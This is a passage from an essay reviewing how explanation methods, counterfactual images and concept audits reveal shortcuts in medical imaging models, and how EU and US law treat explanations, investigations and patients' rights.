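Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, give overall brightness as an example of the difficulty, because it doesn't belong to any particular pixels. Auditors can look for such shortcuts in the data instead. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that each look for one kind of shortcut. If such a program can separate COVID-19 X-rays from the others better than chance, a model could learn that shortcut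 from the data. These programs found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test doesn't show whether a given model uses the shortcut, but developers can run it before training a model.

### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect their networks, which had already failed in Spain. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help an engineer who has no such suspicion notice a fault. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays by bone age. To produce faulty networks, they added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the training X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays changed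 its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The team then compared each network's maps of tagged films with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means that the two are identical:

| Method | Faulty network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
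| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the network doesn't use it. An auditor who rejected every model with a highlighted tag would reject many sound ones, so the editing step in DeGrave and colleagues' audit was essential.

An auditor whose sample contains no tagged films will find the fault harder to detect. On untagged films, the maps from faulty and normal networks differed, with a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, but an auditor with only one network can't make that comparison. Maps from two equally good networks can also differ this much, as Arun and colleagues found when they retrained theirs. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, all the methods performed poorly even on films that contained it.

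Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for a faulty model was 4 with predictions alone. It was 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants knew which shortcuts to look for. Participants rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, only when they saw a test of named concepts and knew about the possible shortcuts. The maps did help participants without this knowledge, who rated normal models 4 and faulty ones 3, but a 3 is unlikely to stop a hospital from buying a model.

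Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They trained a program to decide from a single explanation whether the network behind it was faulty. Given heat maps of simple shapes, the program was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. This counts against the view that maps contain no trace of an unknown or spread-out shortcut. But for each shortcut, the program had learned from 70 faulty and 70 clean networks, and a developer could train such networks only by planting a shortcut they already suspected.

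### Audits with generated images

An auditor using a heat map has to guess what to change in the image. In newer audits, researchers make edited copies of real images, called counterfactual images, and see how the model's answer changes. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, point out that nobody can make the same edit to a real patient, so it is hard to check whether the patient's diagnosis would change too. An auditor doesn't need to check this, because the audit only concerns what the model does.

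Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, used an image generator to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays and ran four existing models on the results. The generator added six of the diseases successfully in 89% to 99% of the images that two readers checked. A model that recognises each disease by its own signs should raise its score for the added disease and leave its scores for unrelated diseases unchanged. All four models changed their scores for the other diseases as well. They seem to have partly learned that patients with one disease often have others. Even in Ark+, which relied least on such shortcuts, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

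The generator may cause some of this. When Cooke and colleagues asked for another disease, the image often showed an enlarged heart as well, in 35% to 50% of cases for most diseases and 92% for oedema, so a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct. The generator may also leave traces that a network can detect but people can't see. Auditors could check for this by running X-rays through the generator without adding a disease, which would serve the same purpose as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes making the altered images without a generator to avoid this ambiguity.

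The team's follow-up makes the diagnosis more convincing. They trained a new model on both real and edited X-rays, and its AUROC rose by 3–19% on two collections and by 1–11% for five of six diseases in external tests. The extra images might have helped for other reasons, but the new model also largely stopped raising its scores for unrelated diseases. For this audit, the researchers chose the diseases in advance and tested what happened, without using heat maps.

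### Audits with named concepts

Other methods look inside the network for concepts that a person can name, such as "sex" or "ruler". In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measure how much of the variation in each layer a concept explains after accounting for all the others. They audited a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Of 30 candidate concepts, sex explained the most variation in the final output. When the researchers retrained the model on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The model lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, although a smaller training set may account for some of the loss.

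The retraining confirmed the fault that the explanation had suggested, but a simpler test would probably have found it too. A model that recognises only sex will do no better than chance when tested on men alone or women alone, and anyone with the patients' sex on file can check this. ICON needs the same labels, but it can screen many correlated concepts quickly, with fewer false alarms than older methods. In a test on skin images, a standard method gave up to 12% of the importance to an artefact that was absent from the model's training data, while ICON gave it less than 1%. ICON also reports how much of a model's output it can't explain, which was about 22% for a model that estimates age from brain scans. Rane and colleagues note that this figure shows that something is missing but doesn't identify it.

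Janizek and colleagues try to spare auditors from having to suspect a particular fault in advance by testing about 20,000 common English words. A second model rates how well each word fits each image. The method then finds the direction in the audited model's internal activity that corresponds to the word, and measures how much the score for "malignant" changes along it. In tests with artificial images, the researchers reversed a misleading feature's link to the label between training and audit. The method correctly identified the feature's effect on the model 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated features with outputs. It failed for positional concepts such as left and right, which saliency maps handle well, so an auditor has reason to use both. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital may not get from a vendor.

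Many demonstrations still begin with a fault the researchers already know about. In *DDxBasis* (2026), the researchers drew a green dot on skin images, and their method grouped most of the dot's influence under one heading, which it labelled "a green dot". *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents to check the features of a pneumothorax model, and the agents' instructions mention that every pneumothorax patient in the training data has a chest drain. These are useful tests of whether a method can find a known shortcut, but Adebayo and colleagues' objection is about unknown shortcuts.

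### Reports from clinicians

Cinà and colleagues suggest that clinicians could contribute to such audits by reporting odd explanations. This would give auditors thousands of additional observers, including some who know about local changes, such as a recently replaced scanner.

In a hypothetical hospital, clinicians see 1,000 flags a month. In 50 of them, the map highlights a marker on the film, and another 95 maps look odd for harmless reasons. If clinicians report one odd map in ten, the auditors receive about 5 reports on the marker and 9 or 10 on everything else. With 20 clinicians, each would see only two or three maps a month that highlight the marker, and might not consider them important. The auditors would notice the repetition, provided that each report records what the map highlighted and the hospital keeps the images. They could then cover the marker and rerun the model.

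Cinà and colleagues limit their suggestion to data with clear meanings, such as health records. This makes practical sense because a computer can count reports that mention "glucose", but a person has to look at every reported heat map. Even clear entries can produce misleading reports, such as complaints about the result for age in Carriero and colleagues' kidney model, so an auditor should treat the reports as leads to test.

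There is little evidence that clinicians would notice enough strange explanation maps to expose a faulty model. In the experiment with 457 hospital clinicians, a biased model still misled them even when its maps highlighted irrelevant areas. Nobody asked them to report anything, however, and some may have found a map strange but still accepted the diagnosis. A lack of reports also doesn't show that a model is sound, because if the model relies on a shortcut that lies over the lung or is spread across the X-ray, its map won't look odd.

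### Comparing explanations with the alternatives

Subgroup testing can reveal a faulty model without explanations. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, so a model may learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network had an AUROC of 0.940 on films with drains and 0.770 on films without. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

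However, someone first had to think of drains and label them, and the labels can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five films from patients without a pneumothorax and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain". External validation may not expose a model's reliance on drains either, because hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with them. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model may work well at new hospitals and still miss patients who arrive in the emergency department without a drain.

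Explanations would therefore be most valuable for faults that no label records and that exist at every hospital. The closest real example is the reliance on shoulders found in DeGrave and colleagues' audit. One example doesn't show how often explanations help auditors find such faults, or whether auditors would have found them anyway by looking through the X-rays.

A randomised comparison could settle whether explanations help auditors find faulty models. Researchers would give teams of auditors 20 faulty models and 20 sound ones without saying which were which. Some faults would involve one part of the image, others would be spread across it, and some would persist at every hospital. All the teams would get the predictions, the patient records, X-rays from other hospitals and image-editing software. A random third of the teams would also get the real explanations, and another third would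 get explanations from a different model, to check that any benefit comes from the explanations' content rather than extra time spent looking at X-rays.

Suppose the teams with real explanations found 15 of the faulty models and the other teams found 9, and all the teams wrongly rejected equally few sound models. The explanations would then have helped teams find faults that subgroup testing and external validation missed. If the other teams also found 15, or if the teams with real explanations rejected more of the sound models, a hospital would do better to spend its money on labels and on X-rays from other hospitals.

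## Whether regulators should require explanations

An auditor cannot test a model without access to it, and a vendor may refuse access unless the law requires it. The accountability argument goes further. If nobody can explain a decision, nobody can be held responsible for it, so the law should require an explanation. But "explanation" can mean several things in law, and a saliency map can provide only some of them:

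| What the law may require | Example | Could a saliency map provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the system | Its training data, its accuracy for different groups of patients, its known limits | No |
| An explanation of one output | Why the model flagged this patient's X-ray | In part, if the map is faithful, because it shows where the evidence lay but not what it was |
| A way for the clinician to check the basis of advice | The test results and the guideline behind a recommended drug | Rarely, because the doctor can look at the highlighted area again but can't see what the model made of it |

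### European law

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, but its main rules for medical AI don't apply yet. These rules cover "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification. Annex I lists product laws, including the EU's two medical device regulations. AI in a product under these laws is high-risk if it affects safety and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Diagnostic software for X-rays will usually meet both conditions.

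The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only delayed its requirements.

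Even in 2028, little may change for many hospitals. A vendor that sells the first copy of a model in July 2028 can keep selling it without meeting the new rules until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in many public hospitals, must comply by August 2030. The amendment also tells the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already protects patients equally well, so that parts of the Act need not apply. The Commission's proposal to reform the device regulations would go further, moving medical devices to a section of Annex I where the Act's transparency rules don't apply directly, as the Omnibus has already done for machinery. That proposal was still under debate when Trevino discussed it in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* in September 2026.

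The transparency rules are mostly about the system. Under Article 13, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, vendors must give hospitals instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. Several other items are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate", including accuracy for particular groups of patients, details of the training data and any technical features that help explain an output. A vendor could therefore apparently comply without providing a heat map, as long as the hospital can interpret the output and use it properly.

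Article 14, on human oversight, requires vendors to supply a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). The article mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help, and a heat map could be one. But an explanation that makes doctors more willing to accept wrong advice, as the written ones did in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, would work against the article's purpose.

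The amendment weakened the Act's requirements on staff training, the remedy that Cinà and colleagues favour. The Act used to require vendors and hospitals to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### American law

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026. It issued another version on 29 January.

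Vendors of X-ray software can't escape device regulation by adding a heat map, because another condition for exemption excludes any software that analyses a medical image. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that such software remains a device. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a suggested diagnosis can be exempt, but not if it also finds the abnormalities in the image, however well it explains them.

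For software that works from patient records, the FDA recommends much more than an explanation of each output. The vendor should describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, so that doctors can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected values in the patient's record. The FDA thinks it helps if clinicians can see how the software's logic applied to the patient. SHAP might help with that, but it would supply none of the information about data and studies. The guidance is not binding, and vendors can meet the condition in other ways.

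Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review its advice. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA will treat it as a device.

The rule relies on clinicians to review the basis for advice when they can. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists could read GPT-4's reasoning, yet they followed its correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. The exemption wouldn't cover a product used this way, because the cases included images, but there is no obvious reason to expect doctors to check advice based on patient records more carefully. The FDA suggests that developers may need to run usability tests "in some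 cases". Only tests that include wrong advice would give direct evidence that clinicians do the review.

### Trials or explanations

Babic and colleagues oppose making explanations a condition of approval. They want regulators to focus on how well a system works when its intended users operate it, and to require well-designed clinical trials at least for some riskier devices. In 2021, they noted that most medical AI had reached the American market through a procedure that usually requires no trial, because the vendor only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They also argue that requiring explanations could keep accurate models out of use, and that explanations can obscure the source of a mistake.

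The number of accurate models a mandate would exclude depends on what the law accepts as an explanation. If the law accepts any post-hoc explanation, it excludes no models, since LIME works with any classifier. But it also achieves almost nothing, because a vendor could comply by adding Eigen-CAM, which draws the same map whatever the diagnosis. A law that required interpretable models would be harder to satisfy superficially, but it could exclude a black-box model that would have saved more patients.

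Regulators could avoid this choice by leaving explanations optional and treating any explanation a vendor displays as part of the product. The vendor would then have to show that the explanation is faithful, and trials would have to test its effect on clinicians. This fits Babic and colleagues' emphasis on intended users, because users see the whole screen, not just the prediction.

Trials measure how a product performed for the patients who took part, but accountability requires more information than that. A regulator also needs to know whether the product's accuracy fell after an update, and an investigator needs to know which version was running on a particular night.

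Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US each spent 2026 moving more of their oversight of medical AI beyond approval and into real-world use. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a report for the British medicines regulator, found that people want accountability to remain clear. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), the report recommends continuous monitoring, and public support depends partly on transparency about *when* AI is used. A hospital can provide that transparency by adding a sentence to the patient's record saying that AI was used.

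### After a missed diagnosis

An invented case shows which records an investigator would need. A 34-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with chest pain. The model gives his X-ray a pneumothorax score of 0.17. The threshold is 0.20, so the model does not flag the X-ray, and the doctor sends him home. He returns the next day with a collapsed lung.

The investigator may not find a stored heat map, because the system might produce one only when it flags something. If the hospital kept the X-ray and the exact version of the model, she can compute the map herself. If Grad-CAM then puts a faint patch over the upper right lung, where the air was, the network probably responded to something in the right place. But she could already suspect that the network had found some evidence from a score just below the threshold. She wants to know what kept the score down, and the map can't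 show her that because Grad-CAM removes all the evidence against a disease.

The other records tell her more:

| Record | What it contains | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Software log | An update 11 days earlier raised the threshold from 0.12 to 0.20 | The old setting would have flagged this patient |
| Viewing log | The doctor opened the model's result at 02:14 and signed the report at 02:15 | The doctor may have relied on the missing flag, but the times don't prove it |
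| Validation record | The model found 133 of 140 pneumothoraces in patients with a chest drain, and 45 of 60 in patients without one | It misses a quarter of the patients who have not yet had treatment |

The vendor's instructions gave only the overall result, 178 of 200, or 89%. That figure is correct but misleading for an emergency department, where most patients with a pneumothorax don't have a drain yet.

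The validation record suggests that the network relies partly on drains. No map of this man's X-ray could have revealed that, because the X-ray shows no drain to highlight. The investigator could add a drain to a copy of the X-ray, run the network again and see whether the score rises.

These records also help her divide responsibility. She can ask the hospital who approved the new threshold, the vendor why its instructions left out the figure for patients without drains, and the doctor how much the missing flag mattered. She could not have answered these questions from a heat map, even a perfectly faithful one.

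A stored map is more useful after a false alarm. If a doctor had put a drain into a healthy patient because of a flag, and the map had highlighted a skin fold, the investigator could test whether the fold had triggered the flag. The map is also evidence of what the doctor saw, whether or not it accurately reflected how the model worked. If the software had flagged the man's heart as enlarged and marked it with a bright patch, this might have drawn the doctor's attention away from the lung. Hospitals that display maps should therefore store them, especially since Arun and colleagues found that a retrained model can produce quite different ones.

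But showing a map can also shift the blame to the doctor. A vendor could argue that the doctor saw the model's evidence and should have noticed the error. In the experiment with 457 clinicians, however, maps that pointed at irrelevant areas gave little or no protection against a biased model. A court that treated a map as an effective safeguard would expect doctors to catch errors that most of them seem unable to catch.

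Article 13 will require vendors to describe, where relevant, how hospitals can collect, store and interpret a system's logs. The Act generally requires keeping logs for at least six months. That is long enough for this case, but not for a small tumour that the model misses and a doctor finds two years later. Investigations also depend on someone reporting the error. HTN (2026) describes respondents to the British commission who asked for explainability but also complained of under-reporting and of staff who didn't know how to report an incident.

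### What patients need in order to contest a decision

European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, in an opinion quoted by the research programme AlgoSoc, took this to include both the method and the reasons for a particular result. The court ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A heat map can't provide that kind of explanation, and SHAP can get it wrong, as in the example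 of the woman awaiting bowel surgery.

The ruling may not help many patients, because this right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, and a doctor normally makes the diagnosis. In 2023, the same court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient might make the same argument about a doctor who almost always follows the model, but it isn't clear that a court would accept it.

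Article 86 of the AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers decisions that significantly affect someone and are based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer groups, argues that the answers must let people challenge the decision effectively.

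This right wouldn't help the man with the collapsed lung, because his X-ray software is high-risk only through Annex I. Annex III includes emergency triage systems and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, the right applies from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't change that date. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether a patient could use the right today.

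The distinction between diagnosing patients and deciding who gets care resembles the exception that Babic and colleagues make for rationing. A patient and a doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, so the most accurate model usually serves both. When a hospital rations dialysis machines, giving a place to one patient means denying it to another, and the patients who are denied are owed a fair procedure.

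Suppose 14 patients each need a machine, but the hospital has only ten, so it ranks the patients with a published points rule. One woman gets no points for help at home, although she lives with her daughter. She can point out the mistake, and anyone can recalculate her score by hand. She can also object to the rule itself, for example because it penalises people who live alone. If the hospital used a black box with SHAP, the explanation might mention help at home, but she couldn't tell from it whether correcting the entry would get her a machine. However, the points rule may be less accurate. If seven of the ten patients it selects would survive the year, compared with eight of the ten that the black box selects, the fairer procedure saves one fewer life. Babic and colleagues' exception implies that fairness can justify some loss of accuracy, but doesn't specify how much.

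Patients may be able to contest an AI diagnosis without an explanation of how the model reached it. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (not the Holm who described the interpretability gap) argued that patients need four kinds of information: how the system uses data, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. They think this requirement is weaker than some proposed standards of explainability and doesn't reduce a model's performance. Hospitals could provide most of this information with the same documents that an investigator needs. In Theunissen and Browning's account, the woman whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy was asking for much the same information.

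Ploug and Holm later argued that patients should also have a right to a second opinion, which another, independent AI system could provide. That would be much cheaper than a second radiologist, but a system from a different company might not be independent. If two companies train their models on the same public X-rays, both models could learn to rely on chest drains and make the same mistakes.
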